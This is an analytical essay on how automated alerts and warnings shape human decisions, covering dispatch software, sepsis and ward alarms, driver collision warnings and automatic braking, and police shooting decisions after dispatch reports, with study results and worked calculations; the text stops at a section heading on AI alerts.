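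The trial covered 1,245 such choices between February 2021 and December 2024. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs taken later, in 68.3% of cases with the mark and 62.5% without it. That is about one more correct choice for every 17 marks. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, so the decision was hard and dispatchers had much to gain from help. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance also fell from 202 seconds to 96, although the researchers had not planned to analyse this.

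Dispatchers chose the marked patient 80.9% of the time. When the mark was hidden, they chose the same patient as the software 54.0% of the time, so the mark changed their decisions. Its colour, which showed the software's confidence, had little effect. Dispatchers followed 81.7% of high-confidence marks and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, though the high-confidence marks were right more often (78.5% against 67.4%). If they had followed every mark, they would have been right in 72.2% of cases.

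Spangler and colleagues found no significant decline in how often dispatchers followed the marks over nearly four years. This is weaker evidence against alert fatigue than it sounds, because the data are also consistent with a large decline. Their best estimate was that the odds of following a mark fell by 2% a month, which was close to statistical significance. Over 46 months, that would reduce the odds by about 60%, enough to lower compliance from 88% to 74%, for example.

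The main result is also fragile. It was only just significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that it could become non-significant if the software that filled in missing data started from a different random number. They also stopped the trial early, for administrative reasons connected with a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias. More cases ended up with the mark than without it, and Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers repeated the comparison when no mark appeared. Repeating it would be a flaw in the experiment, but would also suggest that these dispatchers wanted the software's assessment.

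Several differences could explain why the Swedish marks changed decisions and the Copenhagen alerts did not. The Swedish dispatchers asked for help at the moment they had to choose, so the mark did not interrupt them. Following it had little downside, because the ambulance was going to one of these patients anyway. They also had only weak evidence of their own, whereas the Copenhagen dispatchers usually recognised the arrest themselves. The trials differed in too many ways to prove that requested alerts work better in general.

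### Sepsis warnings and ward alarms

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was one of the first conditions for which hospitals used machine-learned warnings on a large scale. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model supplied by Epic, an American records company. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). At a threshold within the company's recommended range, the model would have flagged 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients, so an alert less than doubled the chance. Ignoring such an alert would have reflected a correct judgment of its low value more than fatigue.

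A later system called TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) had better results. Clinicians at five hospitals could confirm or dismiss each of its alerts, though they left some unreviewed. In 2022 Adams, Henry and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the rest. But the alerts were not randomised. Prompt confirmation may have been more common where staff had more time or the illness was easier to recognise, either of which could also improve survival.

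*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alarms from wearable monitors on hospital wards. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Frequent false alarms interrupted nurses and led some to ignore alarms, including ones that could have signalled a real deterioration. Some staff disabled the alarms or avoided using them. A nurse may reasonably discount an unreliable alarm, but after disabling it can no longer notice if it becomes more accurate.

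### Whether fewer alerts mean more missed patients

The usual objection to reducing alerts is that some patients will then go unnoticed. With the same software, raising the threshold does reduce the number of patients it flags. But a flagged patient benefits only if somebody acts. Among the patients whom staff would otherwise miss, let $H$ be the share the software flags and $r$ the share of those alerts that staff act on. The alerts then save a share $H\,r$ of these patients, and raising the threshold saves more of them only if

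$$\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}}>\frac{H_{\text{old}}}{H_{\text{new}}}$$

The software flagged 46% of the cardiac arrests that dispatchers had missed in the Copenhagen recordings. Suppose a higher threshold reduced that to 36%. If dispatchers had been acting on half of the alerts for these arrests at the original threshold, they would need to act on at least 64% at the higher one for the change to save more patients. A smaller rise could still be worthwhile because fewer ambulances would be sent unnecessarily, but more arrests would go unrecognised.

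It is unclear whether people respond much more often when alerts become rarer. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians overrode a smaller share of alerts after their hospital removed irrelevant ones. They also cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. If staff override alerts mainly because earlier ones were often wrong, reducing the number will help only if the remaining alerts are right more often and staff know it.

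Some alerts can be removed without reducing detection. In the New York clinics, about a quarter of the reminders and almost a third of the drug warnings repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient within the year. Removing a repeat leaves the first warning in place, although the repeat may still matter if the patient's condition has changed. Where clinicians accept fewer than one in a hundred drug warnings, even a large cut would remove few that they would have accepted.

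The objection is much stronger for the Copenhagen alerts. Five alerts a day is a small burden and a missed cardiac arrest is usually fatal, so fatigue gives the centre little reason to raise the threshold. The centre would probably do better to keep the alerts and ask less of the dispatcher each time. Most alerts would prompt only a question about breathing, and the dispatcher would send an ambulance immediately only for the strongest ones.

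## Warnings to drivers: attention and the seconds available

The Copenhagen dispatchers took about 20 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest after the software flagged it. A driver who gets a collision warning may have less than two seconds, so even a correct warning can come too late to help.

### How much warning a driver needs

For a driver approaching a stationary car, the time budget after a warning runs out when the distance left equals the distance the brakes need. A car that travels at speed $v$ and slows at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in $v/2a$ seconds. The time budget is therefore

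$$\text{time budget}=\text{time to collision}-\frac{v}{2a}$$

where the time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if it kept its speed.

At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 metres a second. If it brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 48 metres to stop and must start braking at least 1.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit something. The table adds the time the machine and the driver need before braking starts. The driver's times come from *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues, 2021), which allows 1.5 seconds to understand and act on an unexpected hazard, including about 0.2 seconds to see it. The machine's times are assumptions.

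| Stage | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects the stationary car | 0.2 s | 5.6 m |
| Warning appears | 0.1 s | 2.8 m |
| Driver looks and sees the hazard | 0.2 s | 5.6 m |
| Driver understands, decides and presses the brake | 1.3 s | 36.1 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 3.5 s | 48.2 m |
| Total | 5.3 s | 98 m |

The warning has to appear at least 3.2 seconds before the collision, which gives the driver 1.5 seconds, only enough time to obey it. A driver who also wants to check the mirror or judge whether the warning is wrong might need another second. At this speed, drivers can decide whether to obey a warning only if it comes about four seconds before the collision, when the obstacle is nearly 120 metres away.

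Braking too late to avoid a crash still makes it less severe. If the warning comes 2.5 seconds before the collision and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car travelling at 100 km/h slows to about 65 km/h before it hits the obstacle. Small delays also matter. A driver who starts braking 0.063 seconds too late needs less than two more metres to stop, but still hits the obstacle at about 19 km/h.

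A warning can also shorten the reaction itself. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which drivers took about twice as long to detect completely unexpected events as expected ones. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) tested warnings on 46 young drivers, who watched dashcam videos and pressed a key to show whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Three beeps sped up their answers. Drivers answered 289 milliseconds after the hazard began when the beeps came at that moment, and 77 milliseconds after it began when the beeps came half a second earlier. The extra half-second of warning therefore gained only about 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres at 100 km/h, and accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower than without beeps.

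Every video in that experiment contained a hazard, so no beep was a false alarm. Real warnings are less reliable but may still help. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even though the warnings had a false-alarm rate above 20%.

### Eyes on the road, attention elsewhere

A head-up display projects information onto the windscreen, or just beyond it, so that the driver doesn't have to look down. This matters because a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres during a one-second glance at the dashboard. But people can look straight at something without noticing it if their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

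Pilots used head-up displays before drivers did. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard describe an early NASA experiment in which two of eight pilots using a head-up display did not notice another aircraft moving onto the runway. The head-up and dashboard instruments looked different, so the position of the display might not have been the cause. A later simulator experiment used identical symbols in both positions, and pilots still responded more slowly to an unexpected aircraft when the symbols were on the head-up display.

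De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard then tested the effect in a real car. On a closed test road, 24 people followed another car at 56 km/h while reading text messages aloud from a head-up display. They also had to call out when they saw the lead car's brake light come on, or a child-sized mannequin or small grey target at the roadside. The odds of detecting these were 3 times higher with no text than with one-line messages, and 5.4 times higher than with three-line messages. Drivers detected objects from an average of 46 metres away without text and 35 to 38 metres away with it, a delay of 0.5 to 0.7 seconds at 56 km/h. The distances are less certain than the detection rates, because the researchers could measure them for only 297 events.

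The drivers missed the brake light far more often than the child, although the light was straight ahead and the child was at the side. This suggests that putting a display in drivers' line of sight does not ensure that they notice what is behind it. The comparison is uneven, though, because drivers had only two seconds to report the light but could report the child until they passed it.

The experiment shows that keeping a driver's eyes pointed forwards is not enough. It had no group that read the same messages from a phone or dashboard, so it doesn't show that the windscreen is a worse place for them. Reading messages aloud is also much more demanding than glancing at a warning.

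### Displays that mark the wrong thing, or nothing

Graphics that outline a real object seem less distracting than text, because drivers who attend to the graphic also attend to the object. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which boxes around pedestrians or braking cars made drivers less likely to overlook them. A further question is how drivers respond when the box is misplaced or missing.

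Wolfe and colleagues showed 100 drivers short videos of near-collisions and asked which side the hazard was on. In some videos, a red ring briefly appeared around the hazard or around a harmless object on the other side. In others, a red bar flashed at the bottom of the screen when the hazard began, without indicating where it was.

| Cue | Average response time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 ms | 87.1% |
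| Bar showing when, not where | 481 ms | 85.2% |
| Ring around the hazard | 479 ms | 88.2% |
| Ring around a harmless object | 600 ms | 76.1% |

The bar sped people up as much as a correct ring did, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing when to look. A ring in the right place raised accuracy by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant, while one in the wrong place lowered it by 11. At those rates, the ring would have to be right about ten times in eleven to avoid making drivers less accurate overall. But the rings in this experiment were right only half the time. Drivers would presumably trust a more reliable ring more, so each of its rare mistakes might be more likely to mislead them.

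Even accurate highlighting may not help drivers on a busy road. In *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022), highlighting improved drivers' awareness of one pedestrian and one car in light traffic but reduced their awareness of two cars in dense traffic. The average improvement across all objects was not significant. One possible reason, given in *Effects of Driving Task Demands and Information Load on AR-HUD Cognitive Efficiency*, is that a complex road and a crowded display can together exceed what a driver can process.

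*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a display marks other objects but not the hazard. In a simulator, 48 drivers supervised a self-driving car. Depending on the group, the windscreen showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line for its planned path, both, or neither. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard had no box, or the green line ran through it, and no alarm sounded.

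Drivers intervened before the collision in 186 of 218 cases (about 85%). The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did, but with only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Drivers who saw boxes alone reported better awareness of the situation than those with no display. Adding the planned path to the boxes reduced that awareness. Drivers who saw both still trusted the car much more than those with no display, so a display can evidently increase trust without improving awareness.

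Wang and colleagues think boxes help by improving awareness, because drivers who reported more awareness also intervened more often. But drivers answered the awareness questions after each event, when they knew whether they had reacted, so having intervened in time may have made them feel more aware.

Inexperienced drivers may be more likely to rely on windscreen warnings. *Differences in drivers' dependence on AR warning information in urban driving environments* (2025) describes a simulation in which pedestrians ran into the road three times, 2.5 seconds ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The warning failed on one of those occasions, chosen at random. By day, novices seemed to depend on the warning, while experienced drivers kept watching for themselves. At night, both groups stayed attentive and showed little dependence. The evidence is tentative because the experiment had only 32 participants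 and the researchers inferred dependence by comparing their reactions with those from an earlier experiment without warnings.

### What collision warnings prevent

A forward-collision warning sounds or flashes when a car is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if a collision is imminent. Some older cars have only the warning, so researchers can compare the two using real crashes.

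Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared cars with these optional systems to cars of the same models without them. She used police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014 and counted crashes per insured vehicle per year. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, published the results in *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), which it later updated. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US road-safety regulator, did a larger analysis. Autoblog (2022) reported its results from 13 states.

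| Reduction in rear-end crashes | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all crashes | 27% | 50% |
| IIHS, crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% |
| PARTS 2022, all crashes | 16% | 49% |
| PARTS 2022, crashes with injuries | 19% | 53% |

Out of every 100 rear-end crashes that would happen without either system, about 73 to 84 still happen with a warning alone, and about 50 with both a warning and automatic braking. Automatic braking seems to prevent roughly a third of the crashes that a warning doesn't. This estimate is approximate because the cars with warnings alone were often different models from the cars with both systems.

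Warnings also seem to help drivers of large trucks. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) summarises a study that used fleet video from 2017 to 2019 and linked the warnings to 22% fewer crashes.

The most recent large analysis, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. It has no separate result for collision warnings, because few newer cars have a warning without automatic braking. Cars with both systems had 49% fewer rear-end crashes. The reduction was 46% for the oldest cars analyzed and 52% for the newest.

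PARTS did not know how far each car had travelled, so it compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. Being hit depends much less on a car's own braking system, which makes it a rough measure of time spent in traffic. Cars with automatic braking had hit others 115,248 times and been hit 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the ratio was 0.76. The estimated reduction was 58% before adjustment and 49% after PARTS adjusted for factors such as the car's age, the driver's age and the weather.

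Both sources of data have gaps. Insurance records show that a car was insured for a year but not how much anybody drove it, and people who pay extra for a safety system may already be more careful drivers. Police reports omit many minor crashes and contain little about what the driver did in the last few seconds before a crash. They also can't show whether drivers took more risks because they had a warning system. Song and Wolfe cite an on-road study in which drivers with collision warnings reacted faster when they got too close to the car ahead but also tended to follow it more closely.

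Police reports also don't show whether the driver had switched the system off. PARTS knew only what equipment each car had when it left the factory, so its estimates average over drivers who used a system and drivers who didn't. This matters most for lane-departure warnings, which can be a nuisance when a driver crosses a line on purpose. Cars with only a lane warning had 2% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cars that could also steer themselves back into the lane had 5% fewer.

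PARTS suggests that drivers may be turning lane systems off, especially in older models. This could hide some of the warning's benefit, but probably not a large benefit. If half of drivers had turned the warning off, a 2% overall reduction in crashes would mean a reduction of about 4% among those who left it on. About 96% of drivers would need to have turned it off for the warning to be as effective as automatic braking is against rear-end crashes.

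### Taking back control

A takeover request is an alert telling the human to take over from a car that is driving itself. It is more demanding than a collision warning because a driver who has been reading a message, unlike one who has been steering, may not know the car's speed, the bend ahead or what is in the next lane. Wang and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of five seconds for the driver to develop that awareness. At 100 km/h, the car travels 139 metres in that time.

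Touching the controls takes much less time than understanding the situation, so a fast response can still be a bad one. Braking in the lane is usually a reasonable first action, but swerving is dangerous if the driver hasn't checked for a car alongside. In one earlier experiment that Wang and colleagues review, drivers who had been busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often when automatic lane-keeping failed without warning. In another, drivers braked later and controlled the car less well after a silent failure than when they had been driving manually all along. A timely takeover request should reduce these problems, but it can't give drivers the knowledge they would have gained by watching the road.

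Wang's own experiment measured when drivers intervened but not how well. The simulation registered a takeover and paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10% of its travel. On average, this happened 1.1 seconds before the collision. Drivers had about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day, and about a second less when the hazard was initially hidden. At 50 km/h, a car has to start braking hard about 0.9 seconds before a collision to avoid it, so many of the takeovers counted as successes would probably have come too late at that speed.

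The drivers in this experiment were also better prepared than most, because they had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then experienced six more in one session. People whose cars have driven without a fault for months would probably react more slowly.

### When the car should brake by itself

A warning cannot prevent a crash if the driver's reaction time is longer than the time available. In the earlier example, the driver was warned 2.5 seconds before the collision and still hit the obstacle at 65 km/h. If the car had started braking by itself at the moment of the warning, it would have stopped with 21 metres to spare.

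Automatic braking can also use better evidence than a warning, because it can start later. At 100 km/h, a warning has to come 3.2 seconds before a collision to be fully useful, but the car can wait until 1.7 seconds before to brake. In those 1.5 seconds, the car ahead may turn off or the pedestrian may stop at the kerb. It therefore makes sense to warn early and brake late, since a false warning does less harm than false braking and the driver may avoid the collision first.

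The main objection to letting the car act alone is false braking. A car that brakes hard with nothing ahead of it may be hit from behind. By the threshold rule for alerts, the car should brake when the odds of a collision exceed the harm of false braking divided by the harm of failing to brake. If one false braking in 50 led to a crash as bad as the one the system exists to prevent, and the others did no harm, the car should brake whenever the chance of a collision is above about 2%. If every false braking caused such a crash, it should brake only above 50%. The case for letting the car act alone therefore depends on how dangerous false braking is, as well as on how slowly people react.

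In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, began investigating about 695,000 Teslas after 300 reports that they had slowed down unexpectedly. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), Tesla had issued software updates early in 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case in July 2026, citing the fall in reports and the low hazard. The cars had stayed in their lanes and had not slowed enough to cause a collision with the vehicle behind.

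This is fairly good evidence that false braking can be mild and that a manufacturer can reduce it, but weaker evidence of how often it happens, because many drivers never file a report. The crash statistics may also understate the harm, because PARTS used being hit from behind as its measure of exposure. If automatic braking causes more of those crashes, this method overstates the system's benefit. For example, if cars with automatic braking were 5% more likely to be hit from behind because of it, the true reduction in crashes into the car ahead would be about 46% instead of 49%. Even then, the system would prevent far more crashes than it caused.

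The argument is weaker at very high speeds. At 145 km/h (90 mph), a car needs about 100 metres to stop and must start braking 2.5 seconds before a collision, so the software has to decide from further away and has less time to see whether the danger passes. A 2024 US rule from NHTSA requires automatic braking to work at up to that speed. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031. Tests on 2025 models had shown that current systems could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. The agency also asked for data on false braking. A safety group quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

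Most new cars already have automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it must perform. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that carmakers have kept a voluntary promise to install it in nearly all new US vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds.

Automatic braking suits rear-end crashes because the danger is fairly simple to detect. Sensors can measure distance and closing speed, whereas a school camera has to help someone judge whether a person holding an object means harm. The right response is also nearly always the same, and mistaken braking usually ends within seconds, unlike a mistaken arrest. Crashes are common enough for researchers to measure whether the system works, and a software update can correct a fault in hundreds of thousands of cars.

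These advantages are smaller with pedestrians. PARTS found that pedestrian-detecting automatic braking reduced crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles by 9%, with a plausible range of 3% to 14%. People are harder to detect than cars, especially in the dark, and can step into the road too close for any car to stop in time. At 50 km/h, a car needs 12 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly. If it brakes for someone 8 metres away, it will still hit them at about 29 km/h, but a driver who waited for a warning would not have begun to brake before the impact.

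## Police decisions to shoot: how a warning changes what is seen

A police officer facing a man with something in his hand has to work out what the object is, often in less than a second and often after hearing a report about it. The expectation effect is the influence of what people have heard beforehand on what they then perceive and do. Some of this influence is reasonable, since an officer who hears that a man has a gun should be more ready to see one, just as a dispatcher should be more ready to suspect a cardiac arrest after an alert. It becomes distortion when the officer gives the report more weight than it deserves or counts it twice, once as a report and again through its effect on what the object looks like.

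Dispatchers can also leave out a caller's doubts when they pass on a report. In November 2014 a caller in Cleveland reported someone pointing a pistol at people, but said that the pistol was "probably fake" and the person "probably a juvenile". The dispatcher passed on neither remark, and an officer shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving. *Dispatch Information and Police Use of Force* (Johnson, 2017) suggests that the officers might not have fired if they had heard the caller's doubts.

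### A report of a gun and a report of a phone

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, measured the effect in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), an experiment with 306 serving officers from 18 American agencies. Force Science News' *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the set-up. Each officer stood in front of a simulator screen with a laser pistol and heard a call about a possible trespasser looking in the windows of a house. A third heard nothing more, another third heard an update that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone. The man then came on screen with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly drew either a phone, as if to film the officer, or a handgun.

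| What the officer had heard | Shot the man who drew a phone | Shot the man who drew a gun |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about an object | 28% | 100% |
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

Every officer shot the man with the gun, so the reports could not have raised that rate, but they may have changed how quickly officers fired. Taylor had the impression that officers who had been told about a phone fired much later when a gun came out, but he gave no measurements.

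The 6% is as informative as the 62% because, as Taylor points out in *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), it contradicts the idea that officers always put their own safety first. The man moved just as suddenly whatever the officers had heard, yet almost all of those expecting a phone did not shoot.

Officers seemed unaware that the dispatcher's report had influenced them. Taylor told the Inlander newspaper (*Study*) that officers afterwards explained their decision by how the man pulled out the object, and that none mentioned the dispatcher. But Taylor had assigned the reports at random, so the large differences between the groups must have come mostly from the reports. Asking an officer afterwards is therefore a poor way to find out whether an alert affected a shooting.

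### How often a report has to be right

Suppose dispatchers always say what a person is holding. Among people who really have a phone, let $r$ be the share whom the report describes correctly, and suppose it describes the others as having a gun. At the rates in Taylor's experiment, reports reduce mistaken shootings below the level with no report only if

$$6r+62(1-r)<28,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r>\frac{62-28}{62-6}\approx 0.61$$

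A false report of a gun adds 34 percentage points to the rate of mistaken shootings, while a correct report of a phone removes only 22. Reports about unarmed people therefore have to be right about 61% of the time to avoid increasing mistaken shootings. Only about 50 officers in each group saw the man draw a phone, so the true break-even point could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

Warnings that are usually accurate can still increase mistaken shootings. If half the people are armed, a caller who recognises every gun but mistakes half of all phones for guns is right 75% of the time. Officers who relied on that caller would shoot 34% of unarmed people, more than officers who heard nothing.

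Software that looks only for weapons has a further disadvantage, because it can alert officers to a gun but never to a phone. If it wrongly flags a share $F$ of unarmed people, and officers who get no alert decide as they would without the software, the rate of mistaken shootings is $28+34F$ percent. Better software can lower that rate to 28% at best.

The absence of an alert might reassure officers a little. It is much vaguer than a report of a phone, since the camera may never have had a clear view of the man's hands, and it gives the officer no other object to expect. If the software wrongly flags one unarmed person in ten, the absence of an alert would have to lower the rate at which officers shoot the other nine from 28% to about 24% to keep the overall rate from rising. When the alert is the reason for sending the officer, even that benefit disappears, because the officer is looking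 for the person the software flagged.

### How a decision to shoot builds up

Taylor's results have at least three possible explanations. Officers who had heard about a gun may have been leaning towards shooting before the man moved. They may have needed less evidence before firing. Or they may have seen the same movement and object as more suggestive of a gun. Psychologists try to separate these possibilities with the drift diffusion model, which treats a quick choice as a build-up of evidence between two boundaries, "shoot" at the top and "don't shoot" at the bottom. Noise makes the evidence fluctuate, but what the person sees moves it in one direction on average. The person acts when it reaches a boundary.

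The starting point, $\beta$, is where the evidence begins, as a fraction of the distance from the bottom boundary to the top. A person with no initial lean starts at 0.5. The drift rate, $\delta$, is the average pull per second, positive towards "shoot" and negative towards "don't shoot". The threshold, $\alpha$, is the distance between the boundaries, so a cautious person has a larger one. With the noise scaled to 1, the chance of ending at "shoot" is

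$$P(\text{shoot})=\frac{1-e^{-2\delta\beta\alpha}}{1-e^{-2\delta\alpha}}$$

A higher starting point and a higher drift rate both produce more shots, so telling them apart requires response times as well as shot counts. A higher starting point mainly adds very fast shots, while a higher drift rate affects slower ones too. The model also allows for the time it takes to see the picture and press the button.

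### Warnings that were right three times in four

*How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) applied the model to students and police officers. They saw photographs of men holding a handgun or a harmless object, such as a wallet, and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". A message before each photograph correctly stated the man's race and, in half the trials, also said that he was armed. A gun was present in 75% of the trials with that warning and 25% of those without it.

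In the last experiment, 118 students did the task both with and without these messages. A hundred officers also took part, and about half of them received the messages.

| | Students, no messages | Students, no weapon warning | Students, "armed" | Officers, no weapon warning | Officers, "armed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot an unarmed man | 20.7% | 18.5% | 29.2% | 13.3% | 21.7% |
| Failed to shoot an armed man | 24.0% | 32.9% | 18.9% | 25.0% | 14.5% |

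Officers were more accurate than students, but the warnings affected both. When a warning was false, officers shot 21.7% of unarmed men instead of 13.3%. When it was correct, they failed to shoot 14.5% of armed men instead of 25.0%, and their correct shots came about 18 milliseconds sooner.

Compared with no messages at all, a message without a weapon warning lowered the students' mistaken shootings by about 2 points, far less than the 22-point drop from a report of a phone in Taylor's simulator. It also raised failures to shoot an armed man by about 9 points, an error of omission like those of bag screeners who see no frame. The comparison is loose because these messages also gave the man's race.

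Averaged over all trials, the messages hardly helped the students, who made errors on about 22% of trials with or without them. An ideal observer with the same eyesight would have used the messages to reduce errors to about 17%, because the odds of a gun were nine times higher after a warning (3 to 1) than without one (1 to 3). By the measures of signal detection theory, the students adjusted their behaviour only as if the odds differed by a factor of less than two.

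The students gave the warnings too little weight in this task, so the extra mistaken shootings after false warnings don't by themselves show that people trusted the warnings too much. Their reaction was partly understandable, because the researchers had told them only that the warnings would generally be correct. The same reaction could be much too strong on a street where guns are rare and most alerts are false.

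### Why ignoring the warning is hard

In the experiments with messages, a warning moved the starting point away from "shoot", the opposite of what might be expected. In the first of these experiments, the shift was 0.07 for both students and officers. The warnings mainly changed the drift rate. When the person held a gun, a correct warning made evidence build faster towards "shoot". When the object was harmless, a false warning made evidence build more slowly towards "don't shoot".

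This worked example shows how the two changes combine, using changes about the size that Johnson and colleagues estimated in their first experiment. The other values are invented, including the threshold of 1.

| | Starting point | Drift rate | Chance of shooting an unarmed man |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.50 | −1.4 | 20% |
| False warning changes only the starting point | 0.43 | −1.4 | 15% |
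| False warning changes only the drift rate | 0.50 | −0.8 | 31% |
| False warning changes both | 0.43 | −0.8 | 25% |

Compared with someone who had no warning, the person in the last row starts further from a decision to shoot but is still more likely to shoot an unarmed man.

The starting point had moved the wrong way, so the researchers wondered whether the model was measuring what they thought. They ran an experiment with no messages, in which 102 students earned more points for shooting in one half of the task and for holding back in the other. Rewarding shots moved the starting point towards shooting, as it should. The researchers' best guess is that people who had heard a warning overcorrected, because they didn't know how often it was wrong and wanted to avoid shooting an unarmed man.

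Several officers and students said they had tried to ignore the warnings, but their errors show that they failed. Based on the model, people may be able to hold themselves back before the picture appears, but the warning still affects how they interpret the object once it does. Johnson and colleagues think the warning may change the question from "what is he holding?" to "is that a gun?", which makes it easier to mistake a dark shape in a hand for a gun. Nobody in these experiments was told to ignore the warnings, so this was not directly tested, but the results give good reason to doubt that an officer can cancel out a false alert by deciding not to trust it.

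It is less certain that a warning changes what people literally see. The drift rate would also change if people saw the same blur but treated it as stronger evidence. The experiment with points supports this explanation, because the points also changed the drift rate even though they gave no information about what any man was holding.

Officers were less easily swayed in another experiment. Barton, Bogar and Kovesdi gave police and civilians descriptions of a situation in which a weapon was more or less likely, then asked them to identify objects. Officers were right 95% of the time and did about equally well whatever the description, while the civilians' accuracy (88% overall) varied with it. This result may differ from those of other experiments because a description of a situation is a weaker cue than a plain statement that the man has a gun. The officers also made so few errors that a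 modest effect would be hard to detect.

Taylor advises using tactics that give officers more time where possible. William Lewinski, who directs the Force Science Institute, a police research and training organisation, adds in Force Science News that officers should keep their distance and use cover when they can. In the model, someone with more time can set a higher threshold, which makes a weak pull in the wrong direction less likely to determine the decision. Some agencies may also try training officers against false reports.

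### Race and the reading of an object

Race can affect the same stage of the decision. Without messages, Johnson's students shot 23.1% of unarmed Black men and 18.3% of unarmed White men, a difference that appeared in the model's drift rate. Officers' decisions to shoot did not differ significantly by the man's race, though without messages their starting point was slightly closer to "shoot" for Black men. With messages, the differences disappeared in both groups. The researchers suggest that knowing a man's race in advance gave people time to control a stereotype. A detector that reports only a gun would not give officers that time.

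Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues reported a larger and more realistic experiment in *Modeling police officers’ deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (2025). In it, 659 Milwaukee officers responded with a realistic handgun to filmed encounters such as a traffic stop. They mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed White ones, but only when the suspect was not antagonistic. In their model, this difference came from how officers gathered evidence once the object was visible, and the officers' initial lean toward or against shooting did not differ by the suspect's race. The type of encounter and the suspect's behaviour had more influence than race, and both affected that initial lean.

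When officers fired at an unarmed suspect who was not antagonistic, they also fired more shots if he was Black (2.4 on average) than if he was White (1.6). But they took hold of their guns equally often and equally early for both.

Pleskac and colleagues had not predicted this pattern. They simulated 100 repetitions of the experiment, and the effect appeared in 81. The simulations were based on the effect already estimated, so they can't show whether race caused it. The main weakness is the small number of suspects, which testing 659 officers doesn't fix. In each of the eight scenarios, one Black actor and one White actor played the non-antagonistic suspect, so if one moved a hand slightly faster or stared harder, the difference could look like an effect of race. The researchers think differences in the actors' behaviour may explain part of the result.

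In *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias*, a Replication Index review written with ChatGPT, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack criticised the researchers for a lack of openness. They collected the data in 2017, but two 2019 papers by members of the team played down racial disparities in police shootings without mentioning the data. The journal version of one of those papers was later retracted. Schimmack accepts the new result and calls it strong evidence of bias. By his figures, officers were about 1.5 times as likely to shoot an unarmed, unthreatening suspect by mistake if he was Black, with a plausible range of about 1.0 to 2.0. "Strong" is an overstatement, because the range includes 1.0, which would mean no difference.

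### From radio reports to AI alerts

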